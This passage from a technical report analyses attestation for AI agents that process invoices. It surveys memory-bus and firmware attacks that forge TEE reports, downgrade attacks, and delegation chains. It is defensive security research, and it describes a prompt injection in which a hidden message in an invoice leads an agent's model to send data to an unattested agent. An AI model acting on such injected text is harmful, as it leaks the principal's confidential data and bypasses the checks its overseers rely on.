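Intel has indicated that it can't fix the encryption on existing processors with a microcode update, according to Chuang and colleagues. A fix would therefore require new hardware.

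### Attacks on the memory bus

The memory bus carries data between the processor and its memory modules. Four recent attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a module and its slot.

| Attack | Target | Time and equipment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap, September 2025 | Intel SGX servers with DDR4 memory | Under 45 minutes, under $1,000 | Stole an attestation key and forged SGX reports |
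| Battering RAM, 2025 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP servers with DDR4 memory | A cheap interposer | Extracted secrets by making several addresses lead to the same piece of memory |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Intel SGX, Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP servers with DDR5 memory | About 15 minutes, under $1,000 | Forged SGX and TDX reports, and stole a program's signing key on AMD |
| DDRop, September 2026 | The same three TEEs with DDR5 memory | One brief visit, $159 in parts | Forged the launch measurement on Intel TDX |

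The times for WireTap and TEE.fail come from *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an employee of Ritual, a blockchain company that uses TEEs. Keysight (2025), which makes electronic test equipment, says the two DDR4 interposers cost $50 to $1,000. According to Kaspersky's *Hacking TEEs in server infrastructure*, an American team developed WireTap and a European team independently developed Battering RAM, and the two teams published within days of each other.

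The WireTap team used a forged report to join the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps its data confidential, and received the seed from which the network derives its keys. According to SecurityWeek, the team's suggested remedies include non-deterministic encryption and faster memory buses, whose traffic is harder to record. Faster buses turned out to be a weak defence, as members of the same team extended the attack to DDR5 within a month, and DDRop's interposer runs at full DDR5 speed.

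TEE.fail was a larger setback because it worked on current hardware. Earlier work had put the cost of recording a memory bus at around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built their equipment from second-hand parts and used it on a fully updated Intel machine with Intel's highest trust rating. They extracted the key that certifies the machine's attestation keys, which let them create their own attestation keys and sign SGX or TDX reports on any computer.

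On AMD, the attack extracted a signing key from OpenSSL, a common encryption library, running in a confidential virtual machine, but not the chip's attestation key. This would still be enough to misuse B's token, because B proves possession with a signing key in the same kind of memory. The host could copy that key even though B's evidence would be true.

De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) describe in *DDRop* an interposer that drops chosen writes to memory, so the processor reads old data as if it were new. The attack doesn't need to read any ciphertext. In one test on Intel TDX, they started their own virtual machine and replaced its launch measurement with that of a legitimate program. Intel's firmware then issued a valid report containing the false measurement.

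In another test, the researchers switched on debugging in someone else's virtual machine, copied its memory and restored the original settings. Each attempt had a 50 percent chance of working, and the victim's attestation evidence didn't change. This attack works only in TDX's default memory protection mode, but the forged measurement also works in the stronger mode.

DDRop's designs are public, and the parts cost $159, less than the 500 euros B may pay out. That price excludes labour and assumes that someone builds ten devices, but an operator could use one device on many jobs.

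### Software and firmware attacks in 2026

Attackers who control a host's software remotely have also broken TEEs, which weakens the protection against a cloud administrator. The attacks below all affect AMD SEV-SNP.

| Attack | Published | What the attacker controls | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackWarp | January | The host's software | Changes how a protected program runs |
| Fabricked | April | The host's software | Reads and writes protected memory, and forges reports |
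| MilanLaunchy and BadFuse | May | The host's software and stored firmware | Steals the secret behind the chip's attestation keys |
| Mior | November | The hypervisor, the startup firmware (BIOS), and a device such as a graphics card | Reads and writes protected memory, and forges reports |
| Skyfall | November | The hypervisor | Reads some of a protected machine's data |

*StackWarp* (2026), from the German security research centre CISPA, reports a flaw affecting five generations of AMD processors. AMD rated the flaw low severity, according to SecurityWeek, but the researchers warned that attackers could use it to steal passwords and take lasting control of a system.

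Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) developed Fabricked, an attack on AMD SEV-SNP that redirects traffic inside the processor during startup. Tom's Hardware reported that it worked every time. Staleus, another 2026 attack on SEV-SNP, gives AMD's security processor and main processor cores inconsistent views of memory (pipogipo1, *Third Interconnect Attack to Break AMD SEV-SNP*).

Mior also interferes with startup, when AMD's security processor normally fills in a table that records who owns each page of memory. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the researchers redirected those writes to a graphics card. Startup finished without an error but left part of the real table unfilled, so the hypervisor could change the protections. The attack succeeded in all 1,000 attempts. In a separate test, the team gave a malicious virtual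 machine the measurement of a harmless one. *Mior* (2026) calls the attack software-only, and a server that runs B's model would already contain a graphics card.

The attestation evidence remains true during the Skyfall attack, which uses data left in the processor's cache after the hypervisor deliberately makes a virtual machine fail to start. The researchers recovered a disk-encryption key this way, though they had modified the test machine to pause at the right moment. They say a real attacker could step through the program instead of relying on that modification. *SKYFALL* lists the flaw as CVE-2026-40671.

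Every attack in this group targets AMD. Fabricked, Staleus and Mior all come from one research project that has concentrated on AMD's internal connections, so the lack of Intel attacks here doesn't show that Intel's processors are free of similar flaws.

#### Updates, and a flaw that defeats them

Many of these flaws have software fixes, unlike the weakness in memory encryption. A's verifier can then require a firmware version that includes the fix. AMD lists updates for Mior and Skyfall dated 12 August, but it planned to give server makers the full platform firmware for Skyfall in November and for Mior in December. Many servers therefore probably still lacked an update on 5 December.

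A version check works only if an attacker can't lie about the version. On AMD chips, each firmware version gets a different attestation key, derived from a root secret in the chip. In simplified form, the starting value for version v is

value(v) = H(H(…H(root secret)…)), with H applied 255 − v times

Version 20 receives a value hashed 235 times, and version 10 receives one hashed 245 times. An attacker who breaks version 10 can't calculate version 20's value, because that would require reversing the hash ten times. But anyone with the root secret can calculate the value for every version.

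Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted that secret using only software. They loaded old firmware on an EPYC Milan processor, from AMD's first generation with SEV-SNP, and exploited two flaws in succession. They could then forge a report for any firmware version, including ones AMD had not yet released.

AMD replied that the second flaw required no action because the attack depended on a flaw it had already disclosed. This answer is unpersuasive for a verifier, since version checks are supposed to protect it from flaws in old firmware. The safest response is to refuse Milan processors. Asad and colleagues note that AMD uses a separate intermediate key for each processor family, so A's verifier can identify Milan chips from their certificates.

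### Borrowed GPU reports

If B runs its own model, A may ask for evidence from the GPU as well as the main processor. Chuang and colleagues passed both checks without protecting either. Their target was dstack, Phala's software for running programs on Intel TDX machines. Applied to B, the attack would go like this:

1. A sends a nonce and asks for both reports.
2. B's operator forwards the nonce to a genuine NVIDIA GPU in a different computer, which signs a current report.
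3. The operator uses a stolen Intel key to sign a false report about B's virtual machine.
4. A finds two valid signatures, the right nonce and approved measurements, so it sends the invoices.
5. B and its model process the invoices on ordinary hardware, where the operator can read everything.

The researchers demonstrated this on a tool for hosting Jupyter notebooks (interactive programming documents) and on a chat interface for a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without TEE protection.

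The GPU report was genuine, but nothing tied it to the virtual machine that was supposed to be using the GPU. The driver version and similar fields in NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* describe only the GPU.

Newer software checks the main processor and GPU together. Intel (2026) offers a combined check of a confidential virtual machine and NVIDIA H100 or B200 GPUs. A draft published through the IETF defines a combined verdict for Intel TDX machines with NVIDIA GPUs in Microsoft's Azure cloud, intended to confirm that all the parts are cryptographically bound. Omega relies on the main processor's report containing a hash of the GPU's report.

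How much this helps depends on whether the main processor's report is true.

| Main processor's report | How A checks the GPU | Does a borrowed GPU report pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | Separately | It can, if B's software doesn't check which GPU it is using |
| Genuine | Through measured software that has an encrypted link to the GPU | No |
| Forged with a stolen key | Through a hash in the main processor's report | Yes, because the operator can put any hash there |

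Combined checks therefore close the gap for an honest virtual machine, but not for a forged one if the only link is in the forged report. A verifier that also required Microsoft's own signature would be harder to fool, because a stolen Intel key can't produce that signature.

A newer GPU wouldn't solve the problem on its own, even if its report identified the virtual machine. B's software would read the invoices on the main processor before sending anything to the GPU, so if that processor is unprotected, the operator can read them there.

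### The chip makers' reply

Intel and AMD both say that their TEEs aren't designed to stop attacks on the memory bus. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the research doesn't change Intel's earlier position on physical attacks, and lists 4th and 5th generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors as affected. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD plans no mitigations.

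AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another attack that requires physical access. AMD also called this one out of scope, but released firmware against it in December 2025 as an extra layer of defence.

The chip makers' position makes sense for an ordinary cloud customer. Rezabek (2026) observes that the owner of the hardware, the manager of the host and the operator of the virtual machine are usually the same company, or companies with enforceable contracts between them. The customer relies on the provider to guard the building and on the TEE to keep the provider's software and remote staff out.

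That division doesn't work if the outside firm is the suspect and also keeps the server in its building. The chip makers assume that whoever holds the machine won't attach hardware to it, but here the holder is the party A is worried about. A valid report still offers some protection from an intruder who has broken into the firm's network. Against the firm itself, it mainly means that the firm would need a cheap device and a few minutes with the server to read the invoices.

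Many blockchain networks were in the same position, because they let anyone with a valid report join from anywhere. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that every network that published a response to WireTap and TEE.fail already had another form of admission control or added one. Chuang and colleagues recommend accepting only processors in places known to be secure.

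### Proving whose machine answered

To follow that recommendation, A needs evidence of who manages the machine. Sakurai's *TEE Anchor* compares the main methods. All of them supplement ordinary attestation, so A still has to check B's measurements and trust the chip's manufacturer.

| Method | How it works | Whom else A must trust | Hardware | Measured delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD's provider keys (VLEK) | The chip signs reports with a key that AMD issues for a particular cloud provider | The cloud provider | AMD SEV-SNP | No figure in Sakurai's comparison |
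| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The owner signs a certificate containing the machine's ID | The owner | Intel SGX and TDX | No figure in Sakurai's comparison |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The virtual machine's evidence is linked to a TPM that the cloud provider has certified | The cloud provider and the TPM | Confidential virtual machines on hosts with a TPM | About 300 ms with a virtual TPM, 550 ms with a physical one |
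| Proof of Cloud | Several organisations keep a shared register of chips and their locations | The witnesses and the organisations that vote on entries | Chips with a readable ID | No figure in Sakurai's comparison |
| TEE Anchor | An organisation signs a certificate containing the chip's ID | The organisation | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, Arm CCA | About 5 ms |

#### Provider keys and owners' certificates

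AMD's method replaces the chip's usual attestation key with one derived from a secret that AMD keeps for each registered cloud provider. A server in someone's home couldn't normally get such a key. The method is in principle only for cloud providers, so a hospital or bank with its own servers probably couldn't use it either. Shen and Qin point out that AMD delivers the provider's key through the chip's own key, so the provider's key is only as secure as the chip's. A should refuse Milan processors even if they use provider keys.

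Intel's method lets any owner sign endorsements for its machines. The verifier compares the ID in the owner's certificate with the one in Intel's certificate for the chip. A factory reset gives the machine a new ID and invalidates the old endorsements, which is useful if someone may have stolen a key before the owner received the machine. The Ritual employee wrote that the tools for these endorsements had not yet shipped, but by September 2026 Sakurai reported that Intel included them in its attestation software.

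TEE Anchor works in much the same way but covers several manufacturers. The organisation reads the chip's ID from genuine evidence once, when it registers the machine. At each later check, A's verifier performs ordinary attestation and then compares the IDs. On Intel TDX, the comparison added 36 percent to the time for an ordinary check. Registering a machine took 5.7 to 7.1 milliseconds.

#### TPMs and shared registers

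The 2025 paper *Proof of Cloud* introduced Data Center Execution Assurance, which links B's virtual machine to a TPM on the host. The cloud provider signs a certificate for the TPM, and some versions add a signature from a physical TPM. This method takes longer than TEE Anchor, but the times aren't directly comparable because the TPM figures are for producing a new signature, while TEE Anchor's verifier only checks an existing certificate. That certificate also can't show whether someone has moved the machine since its registration. Sakurai objects that a TPM adds its own weaknesses, some of which attackers can exploit without physical access.

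The Proof of Cloud Alliance shares a name with that paper but is a separate project. It suits a group whose members don't want to rely on one company's signature. When the Ritual employee reviewed it, only the first of its three planned levels was operating. At that level, people verify that particular hardware is under a particular provider's control. The second level would add the TPM method, and the third would monitor machines continuously. Human visits are slow to organise for thousands of processors, and the reliability of each entry in the register depends on the visit. If someone later moves the server to a garage, the register may still list it at the data centre.

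#### Choosing whose signature to accept

With TEE Anchor and Intel's endorsements, the outside firm could sign certificates for its own servers. Those certificates would prove only that the servers belong to the firm, which doesn't help if A suspects the firm. A has to choose in advance which organisations it trusts to guard a machine, and accept certificates only from them. The firm would then have to rent space or servers from one of those organisations.

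The large cloud providers already sign some evidence about their machines, though in different ways. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*:

- Microsoft signs a certificate for the virtual TPM of each confidential machine in Azure. The underlying hardware report measures Microsoft's own software layer, not the customer's operating system.
- Amazon signs the evidence for its Nitro Enclaves directly. These don't encrypt memory, so they offer no protection from an Amazon employee with physical access.
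- Google's ordinary TDX and SEV-SNP reports contained no statement from Google about who kept the machine. Google does sign evidence for Confidential Space, a service that runs customers' containers.

Google's omission matters because Google publishes the firmware for its confidential machines. Anyone with suitable hardware can run that firmware in a basement and produce a TDX report that looks exactly like one from Google's data centre. Google was reportedly working on a way to link reports to its own machines at the time.

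For the invoice job, A could ask the outside firm to run B on Azure, and then check Microsoft's signature along with the measurements. TEE Anchor would be simpler if a provider adopted it, but Sakurai's implementation is a prototype and leaves open how providers should distribute their certificates.

### A forged report from a private flat

Suppose an employee of the outside firm keeps a second-hand Intel server in a private flat. The employee uses an attack like TEE.fail to steal the server's attestation key, then runs an altered B on a laptop. When A offers the invoice job, the laptop answers in B's place.

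| A's check | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Signature and certificates | Pass | Intel certified the server before the theft |
| Nonce | Pass | The laptop signs a new report for every request |
| Measurements | Pass | The laptop copies the approved values into the report |
| Token tied to B's key | Pass | The laptop creates the key and puts the public half in the report |
| Evidence tied to the connection | Pass | The laptop really is the other end of the connection, so it knows the shared secret |
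| Ownership | Fail | No organisation that A trusts has signed the server's ID |

Without the ownership check, A issues the token and sends the invoices. The employee can copy them, pay out up to 500 euros and report that the job is complete. The checks on nonces, keys and connections don't prevent this, because they all depend on the stolen key.

With the check, A rejects the report before sending anything. The employee could download and present a trusted data centre's certificate, but it contains a different ID. Changing the ID in the report wouldn't help either, because Intel's certificate ties the stolen key to the server it came from.

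The employee could also pass the ownership check by renting a machine in the trusted data centre, running the approved B on it and forwarding its genuine report. But that report would cover the rented machine's connection and key, so the laptop could neither read the invoices nor use the token. A therefore needs both the ownership check and the earlier ones.

### Dishonest insiders and legal orders

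An ownership certificate only moves A's trust from the outside firm to the organisation that guards the machine. De Meulemeester and colleagues list technicians, contractors and other data-centre insiders among the people who could install DDRop's interposer. Someone could also install it while a server is in transit, and the server would still have a valid certificate when it entered service. An insider who stole a certified machine's key could use it from anywhere until the organisation withdrew the certificate.

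Large data centres make this difficult. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes armed guards, biometric locks and six layers of access control at Google's sites. Someone would have to bring in a device, attach it to the right server and leave without being noticed. An invoice job worth a few hundred euros is very unlikely to justify that risk.

An administrator who uses a software attack such as Mior doesn't have to get past the guards, and the ownership check passes because the machine belongs to the right organisation. A has to rely on firmware updates against this attack, and should set a minimum firmware version for machines in trusted data centres too.

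A government could also order the provider to cooperate. In 2023, the US government issued more than 11,000 national security letters, which demand records and can forbid the recipient from telling the customer. The Ritual employee suggests an agency might combine a cloud provider's access with keys held by the chip's manufacturer, but calls this speculative. The post also quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on Google's confidential machines, as saying the technology is meant to make forced disclosure too expensive, not to remove the need to trust the host.

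A can reduce the risk of a false result by giving the same invoices to two agents at unrelated providers, and paying only if they agree. This increases the risk of a leak, however, because either provider could copy the invoices. If each has a 1 percent chance of being compromised, independently of the other, then

chance that both are compromised = 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01%

chance that at least one is compromised = 1 − 0.99 × 0.99 = 1.99%

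The second agent makes an undetected wrong payment about a hundred times less likely but almost doubles the chance that someone copies the invoices. It would be a reasonable precaution for a large payment based on ordinary invoices, but a poor one for medical records.

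## Mixed hardware and chains of agents

The checks described so far assume that B runs on a recent server with a TEE. Suppose instead that the outside firm runs B on whatever machine is free. The firm has AMD and Intel servers, Arm devices that collect scans at clients' offices, staff laptops and phones, and a rack of older GPUs. For difficult invoices, B also uses an API to call a closed model, whose weights the provider keeps private. Some of these machines can produce good evidence, but others can't produce any.

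### What each machine can prove

| Machine | Who vouches for the signing key | What the evidence covers | What A still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD server | AMD | The virtual machine at launch, including the kernel if the host loads it directly | What the machine loaded later, unless it has a virtual TPM |
| Intel server | Intel | The virtual firmware at launch, and whatever software adds to the runtime registers | Anything the software didn't record |
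| Recent NVIDIA GPU | NVIDIA | The GPU's firmware and settings | Which model it is running |
| Older GPU | Nobody | Nothing | Everything |
| Arm device | Usually the device's maker | Usually the startup software | Often, which agent is running |
| Laptop with a TPM | The TPM's maker | How the laptop started | Whether someone is reading B's memory |
| Android phone | Google | The key's storage, the phone's startup state and the app that requested the key | What the app is doing with the data |
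| iPhone | Apple | That the key belongs to a genuine copy of a particular app | The same |
| Closed model API | Usually nobody | Only the provider's domain name, through its TLS certificate | The weights and the server's software |

Laptops have fewer options than servers because Intel dropped SGX from its consumer processors. Flashbots, a blockchain research company, writes that TEE makers have since marketed their products as cloud-only.

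The term "launch measurement" can cover different things in AMD and Intel attestation reports. Suppose the firm installs a modified kernel on both an AMD server and an Intel server. On AMD, the launch measurement changes if the host loaded the kernel directly. On Intel, it covers only the virtual firmware, so it stays the same and the change appears in a runtime register. A rule that "the launch measurement must match" would then catch the modified kernel on the AMD server but miss it on the Intel server.

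The cloud provider also affects what a report means. *Platform Baselines* (2026) compares five cloud platforms and concludes that every one "requires a trust decision". On Google's Intel machines, according to the paper, Intel's certificates support the signature, but Google's closed-source hypervisor controls what goes into the launch measurement.

A virtual TPM can hide some of these differences. CNCF (2025), the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, describes a design that runs one in a protected part of each machine, at the highest privilege level on AMD and in a separate partition on Intel. The verifier can then check measurements the same way on both. A should still check the processor's own report, because otherwise the firm could run the virtual TPM as an ordinary program and make it report anything.

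### One verifier for many kinds of evidence

Kurtz and Krawiecka treat the IETF's attestation architecture as the standard framework for mixed hardware. It defines a common set of roles, but somebody still has to write code to read each manufacturer's reports. A verification service does this once for many clients and returns every result in one format. If 20 companies each wrote code for five kinds of evidence, they would need 100 pieces of software, compared with 25 if they shared a service.

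Phala's *Attestation Integration* describes a small example in which Phala's key service accepts Intel TDX evidence from Google's cloud and Nitro evidence from Amazon's, and checks either kind before it releases a key.

The verdict should include at least the type of hardware, the layers measured, the firmware version and the organisation that guards the machine. If the service returns only "pass", A can't tell a server in a guarded data centre from one in the firm's own office, and would have to give both the same authority.

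A shared service is also a valuable target, because someone who steals its signing key can issue a favourable verdict for any machine from any maker without attacking a chip. *TEE engineering Part 1* criticises cloud providers' attestation services because outsiders can't audit them, though it says they protect against physical attacks better than ordinary remote attestation does. If the shared service goes offline, B can't renew its 10-minute token, and all of A's delegated work stops within 10 minutes.

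A could use three independent services and accept a verdict when any two agree, so one dishonest service couldn't approve a bad machine by itself. If each service is offline 0.1 percent of the time, independently of the others, relying on one would leave A without verdicts for nearly nine hours a year. Requiring two out of three would reduce this to about a minute and a half. But services that run the same checking software could have the same bugs.

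Guidance for such services is still developing. MITRE's *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026) did not include controls for AI workloads or guidance on GPUs until March, and it was still a draft for public review in July.

For the invoice job, A already runs its own verifier. A can keep the work manageable by supporting detailed checks only for AMD, Intel and recent NVIDIA hardware, and giving every other machine so little authority that detailed checks aren't worth the effort.

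### Four tiers for the invoice job

A could refuse every machine that can't attest, but *AI Identity* argues that strict requirements exclude legitimate agents whose owners lack the money or staff to meet them. People then move the blocked agents to channels that nobody logs. The report suggests research into tiered checks that apply strong requirements only to high-risk decisions.

A's policy might look like this:

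| Tier | Evidence required | Spending limit | Data access | Token lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | AMD or Intel evidence tied to B's key and connection, GPU evidence if B runs a model on one, and proof that a trusted organisation guards the machine | 500 euros per job | One supplier's complete invoices | 10 minutes |
| Small payments | The same evidence for B, but the firm keeps the server itself or B calls an unattested model | 50 euros per job, and 200 euros a day for the whole firm | Non-confidential invoices, with bank details removed | 5 minutes |
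| Proposals only | TPM or phone evidence | None. A person or an agent in the full tier must approve each payment | One non-confidential invoice at a time | 2 minutes |
| Open | None | None | Only documents that A could publish | No token |

Without the daily limit, a dishonest firm in the small-payments tier could take 50 euros from each of the about 27 jobs that A delegates a day, or about 1,350 euros in total. The payment service can send money to the account that the supplier registered, so B doesn't need the bank details.

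The tiers differ mainly in money and data, because a shorter token lifetime does little against a host that is dishonest from the start.

The open tier can still be useful for work that A can check with little effort. For example, an unattested machine could convert a published price list into a spreadsheet, and A could compare a few rows with the original.

Some actions shouldn't be available to agents in any tier. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* reserves its most sensitive level for humans, and A could do the same for changes to a supplier's registered bank account.

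### The downgrade attack

An attacker may be able to avoid attestation by pretending a machine doesn't support it. Suppose B normally runs on an AMD server in the full tier. The operator switches off the TEE, starts an altered B on the same server and tells A that the hardware is too old to attest. If A's issuer responds with the usual 500-euro token so work can continue, the operator has bypassed every check in the exchange.

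Someone on the network could try something similar by deleting B's evidence from its messages or flooding the verification service until it goes offline. A fallback that A added for emergencies would then become the easiest route for an attacker.

A can prevent this with a simple rule:

authority with some evidence removed ≤ authority with all the evidence

An attacker can always withhold evidence, but never gains anything by doing so under this rule. In the example, the operator would drop from the full tier to the open tier and get no token. Deleting messages or disabling the verifier would delay the work but wouldn't give anyone access to the money.

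Under the rule, a machine with a bad report can hide it and claim to have none. A therefore has to design the open tier as though every machine in it were hostile.

The operator can also choose the weakest hardware that a tier accepts. If A puts all AMD servers in the full tier, the operator will use a Milan processor, whose root secret Shen and Qin extracted with software alone. A should place Milan servers in the open tier, along with machines with debugging switched on.

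A should also record which tier each server normally reaches. If a server attested successfully yesterday but reports today that it can't, A should give it the lower tier and have someone investigate.

### Substitutes for a TEE

If B runs on a machine without a TEE, other techniques can provide some evidence that its answer is genuine, but none of them hides the invoices from B's host. A could use that evidence to justify a small payment, but not to give the machine access to confidential data.

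#### Verifiable execution traces

Grigor and colleagues proposed verifiable execution traces (VET) in December 2025. An identity document lists B's model and tools and specifies how to check each. B's host then supplies a record of the steps behind an answer, with a proof for each step. A accepts the answer if all the proofs are valid and the steps fit together.

When a model runs behind an API, B's host can use a Web Proof. The host and an independent notary jointly set up the TLS connection to the provider, and neither can complete it alone. Only the host can read the messages. The notary signs a commitment to the exchange, and the host can later reveal parts of the exchange to A while keeping its API key hidden. This proves that the provider returned a particular answer to a particular request.

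A TEE proxy is a faster alternative. The host sends its requests through a relay that runs in a TEE and signs a record of them. The relay handles the unencrypted text, so Grigor and colleagues recommend it mainly for public data such as market prices.

They timed both methods with a 500-byte request and a 1 KB answer:

| Model | Direct call | TEE proxy | Web Proof, first message | Web Proof, 32nd message |
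|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.18 s | 2.29 s | 3.30 s | 7.30 s |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 s | 1.97 s | 2.46 s | 6.61 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 s | 4.68 s | 5.34 s | 8.86 s |
| Mistral 3B | 0.75 s | 0.76 s | 1.33 s | 5.94 s |
| Mistral 8B | 0.90 s | 1.06 s | 1.59 s | 6.03 s |

According to the paper, Web Proofs typically take less than three times as long as a direct call. But by the 32nd message, four of the five models exceeded that, because each request includes the whole conversation so far. An invoice job with one or two calls would avoid most of this delay. Limits on data size are more likely to cause trouble. The public notary accepted only 4 KB of outgoing data per session, and the researchers' own notary accepted 64 KB. The text of an invoice would fit, but a scanned page often wouldn't.

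Web Proofs also depend on the provider behaving correctly. They would have stayed valid after the intruder replaced Prime Intellect's model, because the answers still came from Prime Intellect's servers. A also has to trust the notary, since anyone who stole its signing key could forge proofs.

Grigor and colleagues acknowledge that their system doesn't prevent a host from replaying old proofs. A could address this by putting a nonce in the job and requiring the same nonce in the request to the model.

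It is harder to stop the host from choosing among genuine answers. Suppose the model wrongly approves a false invoice 5 percent of the time. If the host asks 20 times and shows A only an approval, it succeeds with probability

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

and the proof is valid. The payment service's other limits still apply, but the proof gives A no warning.

#### Running the model again

*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* suggests rerunning the model on B's recorded inputs, which is a software alternative to a TEE. But language models can give different answers to the same input. In 15,120 comparisons of nine models from seven providers, the most and least repeatable models differed by a factor of 5.8. A looser threshold for acceptable differences rejects fewer honest answers but lets more altered ones through.

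Checking a random sample gives A a limit on how often B could have cheated. If B's answers fail the test for a fraction ε of jobs, B passes n random checks with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. If A is willing to be wrong with probability α, then after n successful checks it can conclude that

ε ≤ 1 − α^(1/n)

With α = 5 percent, A needs 299 successful checks to bound the cheating rate at about 1 percent of jobs. The same number of checks would have about a 26 percent chance of catching a host that cheats on one job in 1,000.

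A payment can also go wrong if the host alters just two digits of an account number, which leaves the text almost identical. A should therefore compare account numbers and amounts exactly, and allow variation only in the explanation. It should also withhold payment until the check finishes. Checking a job roughly doubles the model's running cost for that job.

A variation called optimistic verification assumes that a result is correct unless someone challenges it within a set period. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that did this for a 7-billion-parameter model on ordinary PCs without GPUs. The method needs at least one honest challenger who can see the inputs, and the result isn't final until the period ends.

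#### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a specific model produced a specific answer, without revealing the weights to A. This is stronger than a Web Proof because A doesn't have to trust a notary or the provider, but it is extremely slow for language models.

Xia and colleagues report that one system took just under 15 minutes to prove a complete run of a 13-billion-parameter model. Another took 150 seconds to prove each word fragment produced by Llama-3 8B. At that rate, an answer of 200 fragments would take more than eight hours, and B's 10-minute delegation token would expire after four fragments. In the comparison by Grigor and colleagues, a proof for a network with only 61,000 parameters took about 15 seconds.

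Such proofs could be practical for small parts of the job, such as showing that a list of payments totals no more than 500 euros. But the payment service can do that sum itself, so the proofs are of little use in the invoice job.

### Adding agent C

B may pass the scans to another company's agent, C, which converts them to text. A has checked B, but C's machine now holds the invoices too.

*When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) notes that existing attestation systems mainly let one verifier check one machine, and that no current TEE natively supports a chain of checks. If A has verified B and B has verified C, whether A can trust C depends on what the claims mean, how the agents delegate, and whether A has authorised B to judge others.

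| Who checks C | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| B vouches for C | A has no extra work | A learns only that B accepted C, unless it knows how B decides |
| A checks C's evidence | A applies its own policy | A must be online at every hand-over and know C's approved versions |
| The payment service checks whoever makes the final request | It protects the money, however long the chain is | It never sees C, which reads invoices but doesn't request payments |

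If A checks C, it should also encrypt the scans to the key in C's evidence, so that B's host can't pass them to a different machine.

A check at the end of the chain can also miss a problem in the middle. Suppose B delegates to an unattested agent X, which delegates the final payment to another attested agent. That last agent's evidence is genuine, but X chose what to send it and could have changed the account number. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* similarly proves that, when checking agents' behaviour, one unverifiable agent in the middle breaks verification for everything after it.

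By the same logic, C should receive the lower of B's tier of authority and the tier that C's own evidence supports.

A signed history of hand-overs can help investigators afterwards. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) describes a system in which the organisations on both sides sign each hand-over, and each organisation's software signs a hash of every result it releases. In the paper's test, all 30 legitimate tasks passed, and the system rejected a false claim signed only with the receiving agent's key. Tasks took 813.1 milliseconds on average, compared with 770.8 without the signatures. The test ran on local services, so these times give little indication of delays between companies. The signatures are reliable only if each organisation's software is trustworthy, so the method works best with hardware evidence for that software.

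Such records would fill a gap. *AI Identity* found no deployed protocol that can prove who authorised an action three or four hand-overs into a chain. It also cites a survey in which only 24.4 percent of organisations reported full visibility into communication between agents.

### When each agent checks the next

A can trust B to check C if the check is part of B's measured code. The argument works by induction for a chain of any length. B is agent 1, C is agent 2, and so on, and P(k) means that agent k runs approved code in a genuine TEE.

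- P(1) is true because A checked B before handing over any work.
- If P(k) is true, agent k's code refuses to hand over work until agent k + 1 passes the same check, so P(k + 1) is true as well.

Every agent that receives the invoices is therefore running approved code, although A checked only B. This depends on several conditions:

- Every approved program that can delegate must include the check. One exception lets everything after it go unchecked.
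- All outgoing data must pass through the code that enforces the check. Otherwise an agent could send the invoices to an unattested machine through an email or search tool.
- Each check must use fresh evidence tied to the next agent's key, and agents must repeat it during long jobs.

A measured wrapper around B, like the one in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, could meet the second condition by blocking hand-overs to unattested agents, whatever B's model outputs. Omega's orchestrator could enforce the same rule for agents that share a virtual machine.

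B's code and C's code can't each contain the other's measurement, because each measurement would depend on the other. A can instead sign a dated list of the approved programs' measurements and send it with the job. The agents' code then only needs to check A's signature and reject old lists.

The risk of error also grows with each check. If each check has an independent 1 percent chance of accepting a bad machine, the chance of at least one mistake in five checks is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9 percent. A should therefore limit the length of the chain even if every agent follows the rules.

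#### If the model decides

The induction fails if B's code leaves the choice to its language model. Suppose B's system prompt includes the instruction "Send invoices only to attested agents," and the model can call a tool that sends them to any address. A's verifier can confirm that B loaded this prompt, but not that the model will follow it. An invoice might contain a hidden message that C is offline and that a replacement service doesn't need attestation. If the model acts on this, P(1) is still true but P(2) is not.

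*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* tested 14 attack scenarios on five models and found that some models carried out attacks that others refused. Fixed checks outside the model stopped the attacks they targeted in nearly all trials. A model that refuses 98 percent of malicious instructions would still follow two in every 100, and a dishonest supplier can keep sending invoices that contain them.

The model can still choose the agent best suited to the job. It should submit that choice to the measured code, which checks the agent's evidence and either sends the data or refuses.

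### CrossGuard

CrossGuard, a 2026 design by Praneeth Kamalaksha Patil, addresses chains in which one agent uses Intel TDX and the next uses AMD SEV-SNP. According to *AI Identity*, it links each agent's identity to its TEE through attestation records on a blockchain. Intel and AMD enclaves can then verify each other without shared trust infrastructure.

The phrase "without shared trust infrastructure" is probably an overstatement. An Intel machine that verifies an AMD machine still needs AMD's root certificate and a list of approved measurements, and both machines have to read the same blockchain. A blockchain record also shows only that someone recorded a result at a particular time, not that the check was sound or that the machine hasn't changed since.

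*AI Identity* reports no speed measurements or security tests for CrossGuard. According to the paper, the journal that published the design, *Computer Fraud and Security*, shares its name with a former Elsevier journal but has no connection with it. A therefore doesn't have enough evidence to rely on CrossGuard for invoices.

### InterSAGE's claim about replay

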